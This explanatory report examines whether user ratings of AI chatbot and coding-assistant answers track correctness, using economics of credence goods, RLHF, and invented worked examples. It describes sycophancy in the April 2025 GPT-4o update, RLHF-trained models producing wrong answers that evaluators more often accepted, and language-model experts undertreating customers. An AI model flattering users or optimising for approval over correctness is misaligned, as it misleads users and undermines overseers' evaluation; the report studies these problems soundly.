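# When user ratings of AI answers track correctness

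## What is rated, what counts as correct, and why the two can part

In this report, a *rating* is any user response that someone reads as a verdict on an answer from an AI chatbot or coding assistant. Examples include pressing thumbs up or down, picking the better of two replies, accepting a suggested line of code, and coming back the next day. Developers use ratings to train their models and decide which version to release, and buyers often take them as a sign of quality. But a high rating doesn't establish that an answer is true, since the person giving it often asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

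### Kinds of rating and what they are for

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, collects several kinds at once. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, catalogued its feedback features. A user could press a thumb under an answer, add a written comment, or ask for a second attempt and mark it as better, worse or the same. By May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes also showed two replies side by side and asked for a choice. Of the 526 people who answered their survey in May 2023, 76% had pressed a thumb and 29% had written a comment. (The sample was young and unusually interested in AI, so these are not figures for ChatGPT users in general.)

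| Rating | What the user does | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Marks a single answer good or bad | Training, comparing versions of a product |
| Score | Gives a single answer a number, say from 1 to 5 | Monitoring quality, satisfaction reports |
| Pairwise vote | Chooses the better of two answers shown side by side | Training, public leaderboards that rank models |
| Acceptance | Takes a suggested piece of code into a file | Product decisions, sales figures for coding assistants |
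| Retention | Leaves accepted code in place for a set time | Product decisions, as a stricter version of acceptance |
| Continued use | Returns to the product or renews a subscription | Product decisions, purchases |

The bottom half of the table lists behaviour that users never meant as a rating. A programmer may accept a suggestion intending to rewrite it, and an office worker may return to a chatbot because it is the only one their employer pays for. Companies still interpret such behaviour as approval. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign that the product is useful.

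Ratings enter training mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its basic form, the language model writes two responses to the same prompt and a human rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate any new response. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. Many raters are paid, but ordinary users' ratings are used too. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used feedback on non-factual ChatGPT answers, together with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5. But the procedure itself doesn't check whether answers are true, so if raters prefer a wrong answer, training makes the model produce more answers like it.

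OpenAI also uses ratings to help decide which models to release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before a launch, the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how they use the model.

### Correctness, and other things worth having

An answer is *correct* if it is true or does what the user asked for, as judged independently of the user who rated it. This independent judgment is called a *gold label*. It can come from running tests on code, comparing a claim with a document, or having an expert review the answer. Ratings *track* correctness to the degree that users rate correct answers higher than wrong ones to the same kind of request.

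Users may reasonably rate answers on qualities other than correctness, such as speed and a tone that suits the occasion. They may fairly give a correct answer a thumbs-down if it is surrounded by six paragraphs of filler. OpenAI's list of training signals has separate entries for whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and whether users like them. For some requests, correctness hardly matters. If someone asks for a limerick about their cat, the quality of the answer depends mostly on whether they enjoy it.

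A thumbs-up given for clarity is noise to a reader who wants evidence about correctness. It does limited harm if clear writing is equally common among right and wrong answers, because the effect averages out over many ratings. It does more harm when the quality that pleases users is more common in wrong answers, or when it is easier for a developer to improve than accuracy is.

Asking people to rate accuracy separately does not fully isolate it from their other judgements of an answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed several anonymised chatbots over three rounds, using separate criteria. They often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and how well the answer was grounded in sources. An "accuracy" rating on a feedback form may therefore still reflect a general impression.

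### How a wrong answer reaches a rating

A user's rating reflects an error in an answer only if the user can detect the error with what they have available, checks for it, recognises it, and rates the answer accordingly. If any of these conditions isn't met, the rating will be the same as if the answer had been correct.

Because the steps come in sequence, their probabilities multiply. As an invented example, suppose 80% of errors are detectable, and users look at 30% of those, recognise 60% of what they look at, and mark down half of what they recognise. The share of wrong answers that get a lower rating is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 7%, which is far below any of the four figures.

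*Whether the error can be detected* depends partly on what the answer shows the user. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 exchanges in which an assistant said something checkable and the user replied. An automated count found that about 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, though a small audit suggests this figure is too high. Only 1.3% contained a web address, though the released records may omit some links that users saw. Without a source, users have to look elsewhere or wait to see what happens to detect an error. Waiting helps when the outcome is visible, as when a user is told about a train that doesn't exist and it never arrives.

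*Whether the user checks an answer* depends largely on how much time, skill and money checking takes. Biswas and Lin found that users asked for support or raised an objection in 28.7% of those exchanges. That figure misses users who looked the answer up elsewhere without saying so, and includes users who objected because they already knew better. A survey by the accounting firm EY, cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), points in a similar direction, with fewer than a third of users saying they regularly verify AI content. Neither figure measures how many errors users found by checking.

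Users can miss an error even when it is in front of them, which is where expert raters are useful. Oliveira and colleagues observed that as tasks grew denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. Confidence is a poor guide to who can spot errors. In the ChatGPT survey, 78% of respondents felt able to evaluate such systems, but the survey did not test whether they could.

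A user who notices an error may fix it and move on, forgive it, or close the window in irritation, all without rating the answer. Among the 78 survey respondents who had given no feedback through ChatGPT's interface, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that users could not change a rating after submitting it, so someone who later learned that an answer was wrong could not withdraw a thumbs-up. An error that makes a user lose trust in the product is more likely to show up somewhere, even if only in a cancelled subscription.

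OpenAI remarks that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is plausible because the user had to notice something and bother to report it. The lack of a thumbs-down is much weaker evidence that an answer was correct, because users may also miss an error or not bother to report it.

The chain covers only wrong answers. For ratings to track correctness, users must also not mark down right ones. A user who firmly holds a false belief will object to a correct answer that contradicts it. Biswas and Lin count such objections along with sound ones, since a transcript alone does not show who was right.

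Confidence, agreement and polish can all raise the ratings of wrong answers by making users less inclined to check for errors and less likely to recognise them. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but that sources, or visible inconsistencies in the explanation, reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

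### Search, experience and credence

Economists studied a version of this problem long before chatbots, when they asked how buyers learn about quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson divided a product's qualities into those a buyer can judge by inspection before purchase and those the buyer cannot. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of a *search* quality, which the buyer can see in the shop, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of an *experience* quality, which the buyer learns by eating it.

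Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third class, *credence* goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after buying them. Repair work was their typical case. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a survey of the later literature, explain that repairs are hard to judge because the customer can see that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or a turn of a screwdriver.

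People rarely buy AI answers one at a time, so for present purposes the moment of purchase becomes the moment of acting on the answer:

- A request to shorten an email to under 100 words and make it friendlier yields a search good. The user reads the result and knows before sending it whether it will do.
- Instructions for reconnecting a printer are an experience good. Ten minutes later the printer works or it doesn't.
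- Advice on whether a clause in a lease is enforceable is a credence good. If the tenant gives in and moves out, nothing that follows reveals whether they could have stayed.

In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit users who had taken legal problems to AI systems. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked an online community about the advice before acting on it. Others acted on the advice because it read like a lawyer's writing and reassured them. The study concludes that the advice's practical effect depended on its credibility, not its accuracy.

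Nelson was writing about qualities, and one answer can have all three kinds. Say a chatbot drafts a letter to a landlord about a withheld deposit. The tenant can see that the letter is polite and will eventually find out whether the landlord pays, but may never learn whether the law entitled them to twice the sum. A five-star rating for the letter could be based on any of these, and someone who sees only the rating can't tell which.

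The analogy with credence goods fits the seller less well than the customer. In the standard models, the expert knows what the customer needs and may profit from pretending otherwise. An AI system can give a wrong answer that nobody intended and nobody at the company knows about. The customer is in much the same position either way. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, describes a language model consulted for advice as an expert whose expertise the consumer cannot adequately evaluate.

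### The optimist and the sceptic

Optimists hold that markets reward correct answers wherever users can tell which answers are correct. Nelson considered repeat purchase consumers' main control over experience qualities, though a weaker one than inspection gives them over search qualities. Recommendations among friends and relatives extend its reach. Much of what people ask of AI systems has a visible result. A company whose printer instructions fail will lose users to one whose instructions work, so it has good reason to find the failures first. OpenAI summarizes the commercial logic as "Our goals are aligned with yours."

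The argument also holds if users are inattentive. Suppose someone notices only one wrong answer in twenty. After fifty wrong answers, there is about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) that they have noticed at least one. On this view, heavy users would form a fair opinion of a product without deliberately checking its answers, and their loyalty would carry information that no single thumbs-up or thumbs-down does.

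Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market for credence goods can keep experts honest if, among other conditions, customers can verify which treatment they received or a liability rule protects them from inadequate work. This supports trust in markets more than trust in ratings, because when a liability rule protects customers, their satisfaction is still not evidence that the work was right.

The sceptic replies that most users usually cannot tell whether an answer is correct. This needn't mean that they are careless. People ask an AI system about things they don't know, so they also lack the knowledge to judge the answer, especially where it matters most. Other markets for expert services have long had the same problem. Patients kept going to surgeons, for example, even though a Swiss study cited by Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that the average person was a third more likely than doctors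 and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

An experiment by Erlei also found that experts can be popular without serving customers well. People played customers in a market for expert treatment, where some of the experts were language models. In one condition, the models set attractive prices, drew more customers, and then gave many of them a cheaper treatment than they needed. However, these were one-shot games, so they leave out repeat purchase, which might keep popularity in line with good service.

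Training on user ratings gives another reason to doubt that they track correctness, because a model optimised for ratings will learn to do whatever raises them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI released it because trial users liked it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The update flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had combined to cause the problem and that the thumbs ratings had probably contributed, since user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The fault was flattery rather than factual error, so the episode bears on correctness only by analogy. In favour of ratings, user feedback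 was also among the signals that exposed the problem within days.

Few optimists or sceptics would claim that a tenant can grade legal advice, or deny that a user notices when a printer still doesn't work. They disagree about how much use is of each kind, and about whether the errors people catch are a guide to the ones they miss. The 92% above assumes that every error has the same one-in-twenty chance of discovery. If a user catches most of the broken printer instructions and none of the bad legal advice, fifty more legal errors won't change their opinion of the product.

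## How to measure whether ratings follow correctness

Someone with access to a product's conversation logs can measure how closely its ratings track correctness. They check whether a sample of answers is correct, independently of the ratings, then compare how often users approved of the right answers and the wrong ones. The hardest parts are choosing the sample and ruling out other reasons for a difference in approval.

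### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of answers from the logs, including answers that nobody rated.
2. Get a gold label for each answer from reviewers or tests that have no access to the ratings.
3. For each kind of request, work out what share of the correct answers users approved, and what share of the wrong ones.
4. Divide the first share by the second to get the *likelihood ratio* of an approval.
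5. Repeat the comparison among answers of similar length and format.
6. Adjust for differences between the users who rate and those who don't.

An analyst needs the unrated answers to estimate the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are correct. Without it, the analyst can't tell whether an approved answer is more likely to be correct than one picked at random. Since few users rate answers, the analyst will usually want to oversample rated answers and then weight them back to their true share.

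The likelihood ratio measures how much an approval should change a reader's belief that an answer is correct. The reader multiplies their odds from before they saw the rating by this ratio to get their new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the approval is no evidence either way.

Reviewers should not see the user ratings, because someone who has seen a thumbs-up may judge the answer more kindly. Automatic labels can also be wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a test made of paired right and wrong answers, and found that their automatic checker had marked some correct answers wrong over small differences in formatting. They had a language model grade the answers as well, and removed those on which the model and the checker disagreed.

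### A worked example

In this invented example, 800 of 1,000 answers are correct. Users approve 85% of the answers in which they find no error and 10% of those in which they find one. Users who check a wrong answer find the error 80% of the time, and nobody sees an error in a correct answer.

If users check 30% of answers, they check 60 of the 200 wrong ones and find the errors in 48 of them. They approve about 5 of those 48 and 129 of the other 152, for a total of 134 of the 200 wrong answers (67%). They also approve 680 of the 800 correct answers, so 680 of the 814 approved answers are correct.

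| | 30% of answers checked | 90% of answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong answers approved | 67% | 31% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.27 | 2.74 |
| Approved answers that are correct | 83.5% | 91.6% |
| Disapproved answers that are wrong | 35.5% | 53.5% |

In this example, an answer has an 80% chance of being correct before any rating. When users check little, an approval raises that chance to only 83.5%. A disapproval is more useful, since it raises the chance of an error from 20% to 35.5%. Even if users checked every answer and found every error, approved answers would be correct only 97.1% of the time, because users still approve one in ten of the errors they find.

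With 1,000 gold labels, the 18-point gap between 85% and 67% has a margin of error of about 7 points. With 100 labels, the margin is about 22 points, so a buyer could not rule out that the ratings are unrelated to correctness. Labeling mistakes make ratings seem to track correctness less closely than they do. If reviewers mislabel a random tenth of the answers, the measured ratio of the two percentages falls from 1.27 to about 1.17.

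### Request type, length and format

Correct answers can get higher approval than wrong ones even if no user ever tells them apart. Suppose half of all requests are for email edits and half are legal questions. The AI gets 95% of the edits and 60% of the legal answers right, and users approve 90% of the edits and 60% of the legal answers, regardless of whether they are right. Across all requests, correct answers get 78% approval and wrong ones 63%, a likelihood ratio of 1.24. That is almost the ratio in the low-checking example, but here the gap comes entirely from mixing easy requests with hard ones. It disappears when the analyst compares answers within each kind of request.

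Length and format can mislead in the same way, if long answers with headings please users and also happen to be right more often. One remedy is to compare answers to the same request that look alike but differ in correctness. Tan and colleagues did something similar by drawing both answers in each pair from the same model, which keeps the style fairly constant. With more data, an analyst can fit a regression such as

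log-odds of approval = *b₀* + *b₁* × correct + *b₂* × length + *b₃* × formatting

where *correct* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The coefficient *b₁* then estimates how much correctness adds to approval among answers of equal length and formatting.

Both versions of the ratio are useful. The uncontrolled ratio measures how well a thumbs-up on this product currently indicates a correct answer. But if that ratio depends on long answers being right more often, it may fall sharply when the developer releases a model that gives long answers to every question.

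Length was a poor guide to correctness in the data Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They collected pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from five standard tests, and included a baseline that favours verbose answers. This baseline chose the correct answer 46% of the time on average, slightly worse than chance, and only 31% of the time on programming problems.

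### Who chooses to rate

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed ChatGPT users and found that daily users were more likely to click thumbs up or down, and that people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. They recruited some respondents through a screening question about giving feedback, so we can't tell from the survey what share of all users rate answers.

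Some kinds of selection distort the approval rate without changing how often answers with a thumbs-up are correct. In the low-checking example, suppose users give a thumbs-down to 10% of the answers they dislike and a thumbs-up to 2% of those they like. Only 47% of the ratings are then positive, although users were content with 81% of the answers. The approval rate is now useless as a measure of satisfaction, but an answer with a thumbs-up is still correct 83.5% of the time, as before.

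The likelihood ratio does change, from 1.27 to 1.84, when it is computed from rated answers alone, because rated answers include more of the wrong ones that users caught. The ratio and the base rate therefore have to come from the same set of answers. An analyst who applied the 1.84 ratio to the 80% base rate for all answers would wrongly conclude that an answer with a thumbs-up had an 88% chance of being correct.

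Correcting for differences in who the raters are is harder. If daily users account for 20% of answers but 50% of thumbs, the analyst can count each of their ratings as 0.4 and everyone else's as 1.6. This works for traits that the logs record, but they seldom record whether the user checked the answer, which is probably the difference that matters most. A more reliable approach is to pick answers at random, ask the users who received them for a rating, and keep asking until most have replied.

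### Why averages can do well when single votes do badly

Average ratings can rank models accurately even when each rating is weak evidence of whether an answer is correct. In the low-checking example, a model that answers a share *a* of questions correctly has an approval rate of 67% + 18% × *a*. That gives 81.4% for a model with 80% accuracy and 83.2% for one with 90%. A few dozen ratings are too few to detect this 1.8-point difference. With 10,000 ratings per model, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.1 points, so the more accurate model will nearly always have the higher approval rate.

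The correlations differ just as much, even though the users are equally inattentive in both cases. Across individual answers from the model with 80% accuracy, the correlation between approval and correctness is below 0.2. Across a group of models with 10,000 ratings each and a standard deviation in accuracy of 15 percentage points, the correlation between approval rate and accuracy is about 0.99.

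Frick and colleagues report a real case of this effect, although it concerns how well AI judges predict human votes rather than how well votes track correctness. An AI judge is a language model asked to pick the better of two answers. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The best judges agreed with about 66% to 69% of single votes, leaving out ties. The same judges' rankings of 20 models had a correlation of about 0.93 to 0.97 with the ranking from human votes.

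Averaging cancels only the errors that vary from one answer to the next. Suppose one model's warm tone adds 2 points to its approval rate. In the low-checking example, this has the same effect on approval as 11 extra points of accuracy, and collecting more votes won't remove it. If users check 90% of answers, the tone has the same effect as less than 4 extra points of accuracy. A high correlation between average ratings and test scores therefore supports using ratings to compare models that resemble those already tested, but it gives little support for trusting a particular answer because someone liked it. The same is true of the rank correlations from Copilot Arena, which collects programmers' choices between code suggestions.

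### Preferences and verified answers

Few studies directly compare ordinary users' votes with verified correctness. *JudgeBench* could be used for such a comparison because it contains 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers under time pressure can't judge such answers reliably and may choose the longer or more plausible one. This argument is reasonable, but the main experiments didn't test it because they used AI judges rather than crowd workers.

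The test was hard for those early AI judges. GPT-4o with a simple prompt got 51% of the pairs right, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, got 81%. Recent judges do better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists starting scores of roughly 71% to 94% on *JudgeBench* for a set of newer models. The same models scored only 59% to 66% on Arena-Expert, a benchmark based on the votes of Arena users. Kimi-K3 had the highest score on *JudgeBench* and the lowest on Arena-Expert.

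AI judges have become much better at spotting the correct answer without becoming good at predicting votes. One explanation is that voters care about things other than correctness. Another is that votes are noisy and people disagree, which limits how well any judge can predict them. The two tests also use different questions, so comparing their results can't separate these explanations. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the tool calls of AI agents, which can be judged right, half right or wrong by their structure, so taste matters less.

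Frick and colleagues also used nine reward models, the predictors of human ratings used in RLHF, to train nine versions of a small Llama model. They then put the versions on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The best predictor of a version's popularity was how often its reward model had agreed with individual human votes. How well the reward model picked verified answers was less predictive, which the researchers attribute to correctness and preference not always aligning. How well it ranked language models had almost no relation to popularity. The experiment compared only nine versions, and because it measured popularity, it can't show which reward model produced the most accurate answers.

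### What changes when a model is trained on the ratings

A likelihood ratio describes the errors a model makes now. Training on ratings changes which errors the model makes by rewarding answers that users approve of and discouraging those they find a fault in.

Training on user ratings can improve a model while removing most of the ratings' value as evidence of correctness. In the high-checking version of the invented example, suppose every checker would spot 160 of the 200 errors and no checker would spot the other 40. If training goes well, it might remove 150 of the visible errors, making the model right 95% of the time. But most of the remaining errors would be invisible to checkers, so users would approve 72% of wrong answers instead of 31%, and the likelihood ratio would drop from 2.74 to 1.19.

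If training goes badly, the model makes 100 fewer visible errors but 100 more invisible ones. Its accuracy stays the same, while overall approval rises from 74% to 81%. A developer watching only the approval rate would think the model had improved.

Selecting answers by predicted rating can have a similar effect, even without training. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose the best of up to 32 answers to the same question. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also a wrong one that scores well. On programming problems, many of the reward models over-optimised, meaning their choices got worse as the pool grew.

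### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to observe people's ratings failing to track correctness. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a Python program to solve a given problem.

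Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For QuALITY, 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments.

After RLHF, evaluators approved more outputs in every setting, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY (from 41.0% to 65.1%) and by 18.3 points on APPS (from 29.6% to 47.9%). With a different reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the rise on QuALITY was 23.5 points. Wrong programs written after training were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on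 the programs written after training, so less effort doesn't seem to explain the rise in false approvals.

The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and the training setup has since been seriously criticized. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the QuALITY passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, had been cut to fewer than 500 during training. Using GPT-4o's judgment, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

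They repeated the training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. This time both models could see the full passage, and a newer Llama model, prompted to reason step by step, replaced the original one. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for much of the gain. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluations.

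*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. They say that cutting long texts is common, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point fairly describes many ratings, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the missing passages.

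Evaluators did approve more wrong answers from these models, so the human measurements still hold despite the critique. But the critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. The criticism is milder for programming. About a third of the problem descriptions there were cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

The two studies suggest that the outcome depends on what information the source of the ratings has. Training made answers more persuasive but no more accurate when the reward model couldn't compare them with the passage. A reward model that could make this comparison, built from ordinary people's votes, was good enough to teach a model to answer correctly. This supports the optimists' view in cases where answers can be checked.

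### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users shows how a company can miss this kind of problem in a live product. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, including a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial. It concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and the model did well on the standard evaluations. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to trust the trial users over its expert testers. The trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. A model that has learned to be agreeable from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will score better in a trial that uses those ratings.

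OpenAI has not published figures that separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm the signal did by itself. Its remedies included adding tests for sycophancy and letting doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help when users eventually discover that an answer was bad, as could hindsight ratings, which users give after seeing what followed. Long-term satisfaction is a much weaker guide to the quality of credence goods such as legal advice.

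## Working out what it costs a user to check an answer

In the previous section's invented example, approvals were much better evidence of correctness when users checked more answers. How many answers users check depends largely on how much time and effort it takes.

A check can affect a user's rating only if the user actually makes it. Whether they made it is easily confused with whether anyone could check the answer and whether this user could do so with little effort. Anyone with a library card could in principle confirm every citation in a 40-page report, but it would take days. Even when a check takes thirty seconds, such as confirming a shop's closing time, many people won't do it.

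### Why checking can be easier than producing

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses Sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to do. Solving a puzzle can mean trying many combinations, while checking a finished grid only means confirming that it keeps the printed digits and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and gives you the product, finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them.

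The idea has a formal counterpart in complexity theory, which studies how much work problems take as they get larger. Roughly speaking, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but most experts believe they are, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve.

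NP is weaker evidence than it may seem that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. As the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops, which is trivial even though no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

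A commenter on Wentworth's post reached a similar result by reversing the factoring example. It is easy to produce a number that is the product of two primes, because you can pick two primes and multiply them. It is very hard to check that someone else's huge number is such a product, because you would have to factor it, unless they also give you the two primes. So how much work it takes to check an answer depends partly on what the user receives with it. For example, an AI system that gives the page and paragraph behind a claim saves the user from having to search for the passage.

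Another commenter pointed out that someone who asks for a program that stops, and gets one they can't understand, can ask for a simpler one. Users can also ask an AI for a simpler answer, which helps when the first answer looks doubtful but not when it is wrong and looks fine.

### Judging AI work that you couldn't do yourself

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argues that in almost every field of research and engineering, people find it much easier to recognise good work than to produce it. For example, an unremarkable computer scientist can spot an important paper without being able to write one. If he is right, RLHF can teach a model to do things that the raters can't do themselves.

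AI systems can also make answers easier to check. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in the code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. This should help raters mark down more wrong answers. It helps less in establishing that an answer is right, because there may be other bugs that neither the person nor the second model has noticed.

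Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training goes best when people agree on what a good solution is, and when a check takes seconds, can run on many solutions at once, and gives a result that closely tracks the solution's quality. It also helps if the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Preparation can make a task easier to verify. For example, an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests saves someone from reading code line by line.

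Developers can compare an answer with their own answer key without user ratings. Ratings add most when the user can check something the developer can't, such as whether a printer now works. They add little when neither can easily check the answer.

Wei also gives examples where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. He says that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as doing the addition. That is true of a complete check, but partial checks are quicker. Casting out nines, an old method that compares the sums of the digits, catches about eight in nine random errors, though it never catches two digits in the wrong order.

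### The air conditioner with 4.7 stars

Wentworth's more practical objection is that buyers often don't notice serious faults, so sellers have little reason to fix them. His best-known example is an air conditioner he found near the top of Amazon's ratings, averaging 4.7 out of 5. Wentworth (2022) explains in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* that the unit has a single hose that blows hot air out of the window, so outside air leaks in through gaps around the house and undoes some of the cooling. A second hose would prevent this by supplying outside air directly to the machine. Only four of the 104 reviews gave one star, and he found none that mentioned the problem.

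Christiano replied that the fault was smaller than Wentworth made it sound. He put the loss of efficiency at about 25–30% and thought buyers overestimated the unit's value by perhaps 10%. He argued that people judge an air conditioner by how cool they and the room feel, and that many reasonably accept some inefficiency in exchange for a simpler machine.

Wentworth then tested his own air conditioner, adding a second hose made of cardboard. He had predicted that with two hoses the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature would be at least 50% larger. According to his *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, it was only 10% larger on the low fan setting and 19% larger on the high one. Christiano's prediction of 33–43% was also too high. Wentworth concluded that his measure was poor, because the room stayed much cooler than the air outside even with the machine off. When he compared the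 high-fan results with that baseline, the second hose roughly doubled the cooling, from 2.6°F to 5.1°F. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he hadn't planned it beforehand. One commenter was annoyed that he had stuck to his conclusion, and pointed out that the machine had cooled the room perfectly well with one hose.

The test was inconclusive about air conditioners, but it shows how hard checking can be. A motivated owner with a room full of thermometers still couldn't determine how much the fault mattered. The 4.7-star rating is reasonable evidence that the machine cooled the air near it, which ordinary buyers could tell, but poor evidence about its efficiency, which hardly any of them could have measured.

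In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument to most of the goods in his house, and to delegating work to AI. Sometimes, he says, the buyer doesn't know what to check. He can't write down a test for which fridge would best serve his long-term values, reliably tell from a medical paper alone whether its main result is right, or easily confirm that a contractor's code has no security holes.

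Several people replied that he was attacking the wrong claim. Buyers can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak even if they don't know how to make one. One commenter didn't much care whether a fridge had hidden flaws unless making a better one would be easier than noticing them. Another said that Christiano doesn't think checking is easy in general and thinks it's hard to judge job candidates, for example.

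These replies are a fair defence of delegation. Suppose an AI system writes a report that would have taken you ten hours, and checking it properly takes three. Delegating saves you seven hours even if you check everything. But someone reading your rating needs to know whether you did the three-hour check, which you may well have skipped on a Friday afternoon.

### When a check is worth the effort

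People have reason to check an answer when they expect to gain more from checking than it costs them. In its simplest form, this condition is

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *d* is the probability that the check would find the error, *L* is the loss that finding it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose you ask a chatbot for the last day on which you can cancel a €200 hotel booking. The answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and looking at your booking confirmation would catch 90% of errors. The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.9 × €200 = €9. If checking takes two minutes and you value your time at €30 an hour, it costs you €1, so it is worth doing.

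Now suppose you ask whether a clause in your lease is enforceable, with €500 at stake. The answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a lawyer who would catch 90% of errors charges €150. The expected gain from checking is €90, which is less than the lawyer's fee, so you are better off not checking. Both decisions were sensible, even though you checked the more reliable answer and trusted the less reliable one.

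Better AI can also make checking less worthwhile. If the chance of a wrong cancellation date falls from 5% to 0.5%, the expected gain from checking drops to €0.90, which is no longer worth your time. Before the improvement, you checked answers and missed a tenth of the errors, so 0.5% of answers had an error you didn't detect. Afterwards, you get the same rate without checking. You save two minutes per question, but your ratings no longer reflect whether the dates were right.

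In practice, people act on their own guess at *q*, and a confident, well-written answer can make that guess too low. They also have little reason to consider how an accurate rating would benefit the developer or other users.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of cost-benefit account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They measured overreliance, which means going along with an AI system when it is wrong. Earlier studies had found that explaining the AI's predictions didn't reduce overreliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations did reduce it when the task took a lot of effort without them. When they made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and relied too much on the AI again. A larger bonus for doing the task properly also reduced overreliance.

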